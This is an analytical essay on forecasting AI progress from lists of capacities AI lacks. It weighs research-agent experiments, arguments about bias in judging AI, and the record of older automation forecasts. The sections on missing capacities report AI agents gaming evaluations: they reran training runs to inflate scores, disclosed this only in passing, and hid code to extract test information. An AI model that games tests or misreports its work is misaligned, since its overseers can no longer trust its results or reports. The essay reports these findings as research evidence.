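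The two agents did all of the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The researchers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The agents' problems began when early experiments failed. One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining 110 hours supporting the conclusion that no method of that kind would work. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

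Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and the core team was already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Most of the failures recurred in a rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them. We can't tell from the rerun how the stronger models of November would do.

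*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one part of research, choosing between proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers felt confident. Fable 5 agreed with the human preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

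Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so it would be too simple to conclude that people have research judgement and AI lacks it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

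### Weaknesses that human lists hardly name

Some of these failures are hard to place on a list of human capacities.

| Failure | Where it appeared | Nearest human category |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating one's own results | Owen and Bye | Honesty, which is not usually listed as a capacity |
| Staying with a failing approach | Kirgis and colleagues | Metacognition, cognitive flexibility |
| Stopping early with time and money left | Kirgis and colleagues | Planning, metacognition |
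| Losing track of instructions | Kirgis and colleagues | Prospective memory |

Psychology textbooks usually treat overconfidence and clinging to a bad plan as biases. A forecaster who sensibly removes human weaknesses from the list would therefore also remove the headings that cover similar AI failures.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, think that existing categories cover much of the problem. They asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web application with three chess positions in which the player can win in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board but often supplied impossible positions, even though they had already loaded software that could check them. The researchers attribute the models' failure to notice these errors to poor metacognition, and their repeated use of a bad strategy to low cognitive flexibility.

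This works fairly well for the research agents, provided that metacognition is split, as psychologists split it, into monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the same model, and the reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made. Across fifteen rounds, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Since they had much of the information they needed, the more serious gap was in control, and a single entry for metacognition would hide it. Monitoring was also imperfect, because the reviews mixed fatal objections with minor ones.

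The collaborators disagreed about what had gone wrong. Their explanations included a lack of creativity, premature commitment to a belief, and functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use. A forecaster could treat each explanation as a separate gap with its own date, even though all describe the same behaviour.

A lack of metacognition explains inflated results much less well. In the Epoch AI experiment, both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. If the scores of ten such runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models recognised that this would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 monitored its own work accurately but mentioned the reruns only in passing.

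An inventory therefore needs an entry for honest reporting, even though psychologists would treat honesty as a trait or a moral matter. It also needs one for finding loopholes in a test. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. Better reasoning could make this problem worse by helping a model find more loopholes.

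These faults don't appear everywhere. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. Recording how often a model misreports in a given setting makes more sense than marking honesty as present or missing.

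Recovering from mistakes may be another missing entry. If every step carries the same risk of failure, the chance of finishing falls steeply as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues compared this pattern with real results by dividing the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time. A constant risk of failure gives a ratio of about 0.32. Leading models since GPT-4 have ratios of about 0.2. People have a ratio of about 0.04, so their risk of failure falls much more during a task than the models' risk does.

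If the risk of failure is constant, a worker that completes a task half the time has a 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of completing one ten times as long. If success declines along a Weibull curve, a standard choice for such data, the other two ratios give about 3% for models and 21% for people. The exact figures depend on the choice of curve, but they may help explain why a model that handles a day's work well could still fail at two weeks of it. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while their ratio hardly changed. Models have improved mostly by making fewer errors per step, so a forecaster could expect longer tasks to become feasible even if the gap between models and people never closes.

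### Sharing out the credit

It is hard to infer a model's capacities from a system's success, because the system combines the model with software, tools and people. PostTrainBench tests how well AI can improve a small model through further training. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself and 44.7% inside Locus, an agent system built for research. With Locus, Opus 5 outscored Fable 5, which scored 41.8% without it. An assessor who saw only the 44.7% might credit Opus 5 with planning or judgement that the software supplied.

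Failures are just as hard to attribute. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their trial because, they report, Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The model's poor result in the Epoch AI experiment may therefore partly reflect Anthropic's decision.

People contribute in ways that a score doesn't show. Lin Yang, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used GPT to solve a problem he couldn't solve ten years earlier. He felt that his only role was to teach the AI to write in a way he could understand, according to a post quoted in *rpd's Shortform*. But he had also chosen the problem, and choosing problems is close to the kind of judgement that TASTE is meant to measure.

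AI can also speed up a job that it can't do alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. For example, if AI did half the work on a project almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take about half as long, even if the AI lacked every capacity that the other half required.

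How much AI helps with a whole job depends on which parts are left for people to do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI on Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, by the standards they apply to staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. If the missing 35% is small faults that an editor can fix, Epoch saves a lot of time, but if it includes choosing what to study, the job still needs a person.

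## Arguments about human-centred bias in saying what AI lacks

A forecaster needs a standard as well as evidence to mark a capacity as missing. Some philosophers think people judge machines by standards they would never apply to one another. Other researchers think people are too quick to see a mind like their own in any machine that talks. If either group is right, an inventory of what AI lacks could be wrong even when all the test scores behind it are accurate.

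### Moving the goalposts

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Less than a week later, a fellow researcher told Olle Häggström that AI was incapable of genuine creativity, because no AI had ever come up with a question on par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. The complaint can be set out as an argument:

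1. People treat some feat as the sign of a capacity.
2. A machine performs the feat.
3. People then demand something more, for no reason except that a machine has performed the feat.
4. So the new demand is biased, and a forecaster should ignore it.

Premise 3 is hard to prove for any particular person, but an experiment described by Stanford Graduate School of Business gives it some general support. About 800 people read an article on either AI or trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. The support is indirect because participants rated what is essential to being human, not to intelligence.

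The colleague's demand also allows too little time. Häggström points out that a mathematical question takes years to become famous, while the best AI models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. A brilliant human who was equally new to research would also fail the test.

Sometimes, however, the old sign of intelligence was a bad one. Many people once thought that playing chess at championship level took general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned from the result. The Winograd schemas likewise proved to be a weak test of common sense.

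The Riemann proof is a harder case. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, suggest that the large number of computer-checked proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof. Traditional proofs contain ideas that people can grasp and share, but the AI proof has so far given them few such ideas. This standard is older than the AI proof, though applying it now can look like moving the goalposts. William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians usually want understanding and not a collection of answers. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), quoted him on this seven months before the Riemann proof. Mathematicians would make the same complaint about a human proof that nobody could follow.

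The proof is still an achievement. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) treats its truth as settled and calls what remains an "understanding debt", because mathematicians can't use a method on the next problem until someone understands it. A forecaster can record both facts by leaving "proving hard theorems" crossed off and adding a dated entry for explaining a proof so that others can reuse its ideas.

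Agreeing in advance on which feat would count prevents some of these disputes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that proving the hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. With earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI had solved only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

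### Games of lacks

Many claims about AI have the form "it can't have F, because it lacks L, and F requires L". Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call the debate that follows a game of lacks. They believe that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans, so they always play the defence. They have three main replies:

- **Not needed.** F doesn't require L. The best evidence is a known example of something that has F without L, and the best examples are people. If even one person can think or speak without L, then L isn't a requirement for thinking or speaking.
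- **Needed, but present.** The AI has L in an unfamiliar form.
- **Turning the argument around.** F does require L, but the AI clearly has F, so it must have L too.

Detectives reason the way the third reply does, though it sounds like cheating. Suppose Smith has signed a confession to shooting Jones. A sceptic says that the murderer must own a gun and that Smith probably doesn't, because most people in the area don't. The confession is much better evidence than the local rate of gun ownership, so the sensible conclusion is that Smith owns a gun. If the only evidence against Smith were an unpaid debt, and a careful search turned up no gun, the sceptic would have the better case.

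One of their eight games is about truth. The critic argues:

1. Nothing can be competent in language without a concept of truth.
2. ChatGPT has no such concept.
3. So ChatGPT isn't competent in language.

Cappelen and Dever first argue that anyone who talks with ChatGPT can see that it is competent in language, so if premise 1 is right, premise 2 must be wrong.

They also address readers who find that argument too quick by asking what having the concept of truth involves. On one leading theory, deflationism, it takes very little. A speaker must recognise, for instance, that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and ChatGPT can do that. A critic who thinks it takes more needs to say what else is required and show that ordinary people have it.

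The critic may answer that ChatGPT doesn't aim at truth, because it was trained only to produce likely text. Cappelen and Dever reply that aims can come from a history of selection. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because evolution kept the hearts that did so. Training similarly keeps the parameter settings that score well on text whose human writers were mostly trying to say true things. The philosopher Emma Borg objects that models mix truths with plausible falsehoods and then invent evidence for them, which suggests that they aim at plausibility. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are also biased and irrational, and few theorists conclude that people don't aim at truth.

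The claim that training selects for an aim at truth seems the weakest step. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, including the false parts, so it favours truth only as far as the text is true. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers would be better evidence of that aim. Reversing the argument also won't persuade a critic who thinks competence in language includes caring about truth, because that critic won't accept fluent conversation as evidence of competence.

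The same replies help a forecaster check whether a gap matters. For example, someone might claim that AI can't run a ten-year project because it lacks lasting memory. Companies finish such projects even when no employee stays throughout, so lasting memory in a single worker may not be needed. Or an agent's files may count as lasting memory in another form. The third reply doesn't help with predictions because it starts from a success that has already happened.

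### Whether AI is already generally intelligent

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that the largest supposed gap of all has closed. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.
2. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside the head, and should judge machines in the same way.
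3. Current language models behave at the required level.
4. So they are generally intelligent.

According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, the four think premise 1 does not require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain or surpass people. For premise 3, they describe three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The second tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. The four placed AI on the first two tiers, and the proofs of autumn 2026 are at least candidates for the third.

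The commentary also answers objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of the answers, and philosophers and other readers responded in the comments.

| Objection | Answer in the commentary | Response from readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't set its own goals | An oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent | General intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
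| AI has no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals |
| AI invents facts | People have false memories and biases | Experts can usually say where their knowledge is thin |
| AI needs far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | So large a difference suggests that children learn in another way |
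| AI has no model of the world | It only has to predict what would happen if circumstances differed | This ignores Searle's argument that right answers don't show understanding |

The chess answer is correct about finished skill, but employers also care how long a new worker takes to learn the job.

Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the commentary, which defines general intelligence by what humans can do but calls it anthropocentric to require one of those things, the control of movement. The commentary's defenders could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, as Hendrycks and colleagues in effect did. But that is a choice about the definition, and it matters a lot because most of the items on the old lists that machines still lack involve physical action.

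Tim Maudlin attacked premise 2. In principle, an enormous table listing a good response to every possible input would behave just like an intelligent person, but nobody would call the table intelligent. A glance is normally enough to identify an apple, he says, but not for a shopper who knows that skilled people have been making fakes. Similarly, knowing how engineers built a system is evidence about what its behaviour means. This argument seems right about whether a machine has a mind. It matters much less for forecasting what machines will do, because a table that always gave good answers would get the work done.

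Calling a model AGI changes little. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that after researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a 2023 model, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. A forecaster who accepts the commentary no longer has an AGI date to predict, but the list of gaps stays the same.

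### Competence and performance

Commentators accuse critics of anthropocentric bias, which means holding AI to human standards without a good reason. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms of it. Both depend on a distinction between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers often suspect AI of being like the student who cheats but rarely consider that it might be like the one who panics.

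They call the first form auxiliary oversight, which is the assumption that whenever a model fails a test, it lacks the capacity being tested. The failure may instead occur because the test requires an unrelated skill, the model has too little computation to work out the answer, or another process inside the network interferes.

For example, in 2022 Lakretz and colleagues compared people and language models on nested sentences such as "The doctors that the lawyer that the nurses know avoids are tired." The test was whether each verb agreed with the right noun. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' input, and the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A forecaster who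 had listed nested grammar as a gap in 2022 would have been recording a difference in how people and models were prepared for the test.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case from theory of mind. A model that can't answer in the required format when asked about someone's mistaken belief may still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story.

The second form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system can't be really competent if its method is unlike the human one. Suppose a network learns an algorithm for addition that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf say the network can add if the algorithm works for any pair of numbers. A network that had only memorised a large table of sums could not add, because it would fail on sums outside the table.

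A critic might reply that human thought must be the standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a place to start looking, but they object to definitions that mention biology. Computers would lack any capacity defined as something brains do, however well they performed.

A related mistake, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, is to compare AI with an idealised person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips as performance errors. Holding AI to a standard that people don't meet is a bias only when the comparison is with people. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that a test people would fail, such as arithmetic with 100-digit numbers,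 can still be fair for machines.

The drawback of the distinction between competence and performance is that a determined defender can use it to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over puzzles such as "if abc becomes abe, what does mno become?" (The answer is mnq.) Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that models could match people at these. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models' scores fell, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting, which models did badly without a tool. One way to test this explanation is to give the models a counting tool. If their scores recover, counting was the problem.

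### Crediting machines too readily

Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the rearranged-alphabet study, makes the opposing case in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She argues that tests designed for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorised thousands of books. AI's abilities are also jagged, with excellent results alongside surprising failures, so success on one problem may not carry over even to similar ones.

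One of her examples is a word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The size is irrelevant, so the answer is 190, but someone who subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. Apple researchers reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included such details. The result is too old to show how current models perform, but it shows that a high score on the original problems did not guarantee success on slightly different ones.

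A system can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a 2018 network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by relying on the presence of a ruler, which was more likely to appear in photographs of malignant lesions.

Her lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, takes the main remedy from research on animals and babies. In 1904 an official German investigation ruled out fraud by the trainer and concluded that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then ran controlled tests and showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

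The lecture also describes an experiment on ConceptARC, a set of simple visual puzzles. When AI models solved a puzzle from a text version, the rule they gave was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. If both solved 80% of the puzzles, the models would have solved 56% by the intended rule and the people 72%, a difference that accuracy alone would hide. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy understates the models' competence, rather than overstating it, when they see the puzzles as images.

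A rule that the designer didn't intend may still be a good one, and this is the main point on which Mitchell and those who worry about chauvinism disagree. Cappelen and Dever imagine a mathematician who works by watching his audience's reactions, as Hans did, but so sensitively that he can prove lemmas and build theorems from them. They conclude that he is a mathematician with an unusual method. Mitchell would want to vary the problems before agreeing. But both sides accept that Hans couldn't do arithmetic and treat the range of problems a method can handle as important evidence.

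By that measure, the Riemann proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability, because nobody knew the answer beforehand and so nobody could have given it away. Mitchell's warning applies mainly when an assessor then also crosses planning or judgement off the list of what AI lacks, because a human mathematician would have them.

### The direction of each bias

Some biases add gaps to an inventory and make AI look further from human level, while others remove gaps and make it look closer.

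| Bias | AI looks | Practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the goalposts | Further away | Write down the standard before testing, and add later demands as new entries |
| Requiring something that isn't needed | Further away | Look for a person or organisation that manages without it |
| Auxiliary oversight | Further away | Give people and AI the same preparation, then remove the suspected obstacle and retest |
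| Mechanistic chauvinism | Further away | Vary the task and see whether the unusual method still works |
| Comparing AI with an idealised person | Further away | Give ordinary people the test and count their mistakes |
| Inferring untested abilities from a human test | Closer | Test the neighbouring abilities directly |
| Accepting right answers reached by a shortcut | Closer | Design a control that the shortcut would fail |
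| Excusing every failure | Closer | Accept an excuse only if removing the obstacle raises the score |
| Scoring accuracy alone | Either | Ask for the rule as well, and test with both text and images |
| Choosing a convenient definition | Either | Fix the definition first, and report how the result changes under a rival one |

AI also looks closer to human ability when test questions leak into its training data, or when forecasters remember mainly the old lists of missing abilities that machines later acquired. Dividing capacities more finely can make AI look closer or further away, depending on whether the forecaster splits its strengths or its weaknesses.

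The biases in the two groups won't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different entries. Suppose developers are working on three gaps side by side, and a forecaster expects them to close in 2027, 2028 and 2035. If the 2035 gap exists only because the AI received worse instructions than the people did, correcting the mistake moves the date for closing all the gaps to 2028. Correcting the same mistake in the 2027 entry wouldn't change that date. The checks for harshness should therefore start with the latest date on the list. Leniency is harder to check, because a capacity the forecaster wrongly crossed off has no date, and it could be the last to arrive.

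## Forecasts made from lists of capacities and their record

If forecasters judge AI too harshly or too leniently, the dates they predicted in old forecasts should have turned out too late or too early. Few forecasts based on a list of capacities are old enough to check, and the two best known were about automating work rather than AGI.

### Nine bottlenecks from 2013

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated which American jobs computers might take over. They chose nine job requirements from O*NET that they thought would be hard to automate, and called them bottlenecks. With help from colleagues, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from the nine requirements. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for each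 of 702 occupations. Occupations above 70% accounted for 47% of American employment. Frey and Osborne gave no firm date, but suggested that computers might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two.

The table applies the five verdicts used earlier for old lists.

| Requirement | Verdict | Evidence up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finger dexterity, manual dexterity | Still missing | A humanoid can pack car parts on a production line, but robots can't handle the variety of objects that people do |
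| Working in cramped spaces | Still missing | No robot can do what a plumber does under a sink |
| Originality | Closed with an added method | The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a completely new construction |
| Fine arts | Disputed | AI makes pictures on request, but the requirement also covers dance and sculpture |
| Social perceptiveness | Disputed | AI's success at persuasion suggests some insight into people, but doesn't prove it |
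| Negotiation | Disputed | Persuasion is part of it, but a negotiator also has to reconcile the two sides |
| Persuasion | Closed with an added method | AI did better than debate champions and professional canvassers |
| Assisting and caring for others | Still missing | Chatbots can offer comfort, but robots can't take over the physical care of a patient |

The clearest change is in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in June 2026 that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the stronger evidence, because people sometimes tell researchers they have changed their minds without acting on it. The result doesn't cover some kinds of workplace persuasion, such as winning a colleague's support over several months.

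AI has therefore met two of the nine requirements in 13 years, while three are disputed and four are still missing. The list has held up fairly well as a guide to what would be hard to automate, but the expected order has not. Frey and Osborne thought that progress on dexterity would come gradually, and that a later wave of automation would depend on creative and social intelligence. Instead, AI met the requirements for originality and persuasion while dexterity was still a problem.

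The figures for individual jobs in "The Future of Employment" show the same mistake. The paper gave mathematicians a 4.7% chance of automation and restaurant cooks 96%. By late 2026, AI had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and no robot could run a restaurant kitchen. Mathematicians still have jobs, so the 4.7% isn't refuted, but few people would now rank the two occupations that way.

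### McKinsey's dates and their revision

*A Future That Works*, a January 2017 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, divided work into 18 capabilities and estimated when technology would reach human level in each. McKinsey revised the estimates in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Its *What's the future of generative AI* gives approximate years for 11 of the 18, judging performance on the tasks that businesses need from workers.

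| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
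| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 | 3 |
| Generating language, presenting output, sensory perception | No change | No change | 0 |

All eight revised dates moved earlier, by a median of 17 years, although only six years had passed between the two estimates. If a forecaster's estimates are unbiased, new evidence should push them later about as often as earlier. Eight independent revisions would then all go the same way only one time in 128. These revisions weren't independent, because language models changed the outlook for most of the capabilities at once. McKinsey's record therefore looks more like one large error than eight separate ones.

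The biggest change was in language understanding. A few months after the 2017 report, Google researchers published the transformer design. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) contrasts what followed with the idea that people would have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. Language models begin training with nothing like a dictionary and develop their own way of representing meaning while learning to predict the next word. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 lecture that systems with no built-in linguistic knowledge worked much better. Language understanding is therefore another dissolved item, because forecasts based on how long linguists and engineers would need to build the component were estimating the time for work that didn't have to be finished.

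The size of McKinsey's error also depends on which part of its range we use. The main 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, gives the earliest year in which technology might match the median person at understanding language. That year moved by only four years, from 2027 to 2023. So in 2017 McKinsey had allowed for something close to what happened, but as an extreme case.

The revised dates are a later opinion from the same firm, so they can't settle how wrong the originals were. The evidence on the revised dates already looks mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025, which fits the new date for language. They gave GPT-4 zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which suggests that 2023 was too early for logical reasoning, though McKinsey was judging performance on ordinary business tasks. The revised dates for social capabilities may be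 too late, since AI was already ahead of experts at persuasion in 2026.

### Khoja and Hiscott's gaps one year later

Khoja and Hiscott wrote partly in response to OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who had said AGI was about a decade away. They wanted a definition precise enough for people to compare such forecasts. Models released after GPT-5 have no official AGI score, so most evidence of progress comes from other tests.

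| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Expected advance | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Below people on spatial reasoning; near chance on intuitive physics | Business as usual | High scores on visual puzzles, mixed results in robotics |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Weak when problems came as images | Business as usual | GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Auditory processing | A startup, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the leading companies | Business as usual | GPT-5's 6 out of 10 is the latest score |
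| Speed | Slower than people at some visual, auditory and computer tasks | Business as usual | GPT-5's 3 out of 10 is the latest score |
| Working memory | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, up from GPT-4o's 38.8% | Business as usual | GPT-5's 4 out of 10 is the latest score |
| Long-term memory retrieval | GPT-5 gave invented answers to over 30% of SimpleQA's factual questions | Business as usual | GPT-5's 4 out of 10 is the latest score |
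| Long-term memory storage | Zero | Standard breakthrough | Some models improve at a board game with practice, using notes and context |

The forecast for reasoning has done well so far. In 2025, an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' scores dropped sharply. Khoja and Hiscott inferred that the problem was perception and that ordinary engineering could fix it. The later ARC-AGI-2 score fits that explanation, though outsiders can't tell whether the engineering behind it was ordinary.

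Storage matters most for the final date. A model with perfect scores on the other nine abilities and zero for storage would have an AGI score of 90%, so any model needs more than half marks for storage to pass 95%. Khoja gives a 50% chance of passing 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance for 2030. These forecasts imply at least the same chances of solving much of the storage problem by those dates, yet the same article calls storage the gap with the most uncertain timeline.

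People could also disagree about whether the gap has closed. The article suggests that a real solution might be lasting updates to a model's parameters, and it doesn't count long context as one. A forecaster who follows that rule won't give much weight to the recent gains from practice, though one who cares about performance at work might.

### Aguirre's fifteen capacities

*At the threshold*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, lists 15 capacities on which the AI systems of mid-2024 were below expert level. For each one, Aguirre estimated the chances that it would reach human level through scaling current techniques, adding other known techniques, or developing new ones. The table leaves out sentience, the capacity for felt experience, which he gave an 85% chance of needing a new technique. Sentience is hard to test, and he thought AI could be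 powerful without it.

| Capacity | Scaling / known / new (%) | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95 / 5 / 5 | Closed, judging by research-level proofs |
| Planning | 10 / 85 / 5 | Partly closed; agents solve unfamiliar games but stick with failing research plans |
| Truth-grounding (not inventing facts) | 30 / 65 / 5 | Partly closed; models still overstate their own results |
| Flexible problem-solving | 15 / 75 / 10 | Closed on ARC-AGI-3 |
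| Learning and memory | 5 / 80 / 15 | Partly closed; workarounds help, but lasting learning is limited |
| Abstraction and recursion | 30 / 50 / 20 | Closed in mathematics |
| World models | 20 / 50 / 30 | Disputed |
| Agency | 5 / 90 / 5 | Closed for many software tasks |
| Self-direction | 40 / 45 / 15 | Disputed; people usually set the goals |
| Self-reference | 70 / 15 / 15 | Closed; GLM-5.3 reasoned about its own training |
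| Self-awareness | 20 / 55 / 25 | Disputed; models notice problems with their work but often don't act on them |
| Embodied intelligence | 5 / 85 / 10 | Still missing |
| Multi-sense processing | 30 / 60 / 10 | Partly closed; GPT-5 still had large gaps in vision and hearing |
| Originality | 50 / 40 / 10 | Disputed; AI has found new proofs, but it was behind people at inventing a training method |

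Originality is classed as disputed here but as closed on Frey and Osborne's list because the definitions differ. O*NET defines it as coming up with unusual or clever ideas, while Aguirre meant building new frameworks, sometimes tied to the creator's identity.

Apart from sentience, world models had the highest chance of needing something new. Aguirre noted that AI was weak at real-world prediction, but that has changed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems with ten professional forecasters on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, when the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. But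 predicting events is only part of having a world model, and the robotics results are a reason to leave the item disputed.

In his entry for reasoning, Aguirre gave scaling a 95% chance, but he also attributed the recent progress to longer chains of reasoning and retraining. Under the definitions used earlier, that progress came from an added method, although Aguirre already considered the method a current technique by the time he finished the table. An advance can move from "new" to "known" to "scaling" in a couple of years, so two forecasters who agree about the technology can give different percentages because they wrote at different times.

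### Combining fourteen gaps

Aguirre concluded from his table that AI was on track for broadly above-human intelligence through scaling and known techniques. Whether that follows depends on how the gaps relate to one another. If they are independent, the chance that none of the 14 needs a new technique is the product of the separate chances:

0.95⁴ × 0.90⁴ × 0.85³ × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 0.14

Each item looks manageable, but the chance that all of them are is only about 14%. On average, 1.8 of the 14 would need something new, since the percentages in the "new" column add up to 180. (The figures for reasoning add up to 105%, but correcting that barely changes the result.)

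At the other extreme, the gaps could be fully dependent, so that the easier ones would need a new technique only if the hardest one did. The chance of closing them all without a new technique would then be the lowest single chance on the list, which is 70%, for world models. No form of dependence can raise it above 70%, because the world-model gap has to close too.

To see what happens in between, suppose each capacity has a hidden difficulty, these difficulties follow bell curves, and every pair has the same correlation.

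| Correlation between difficulties | Chance that none of the 14 needs a new technique |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 56% |
| 1 | 70% |

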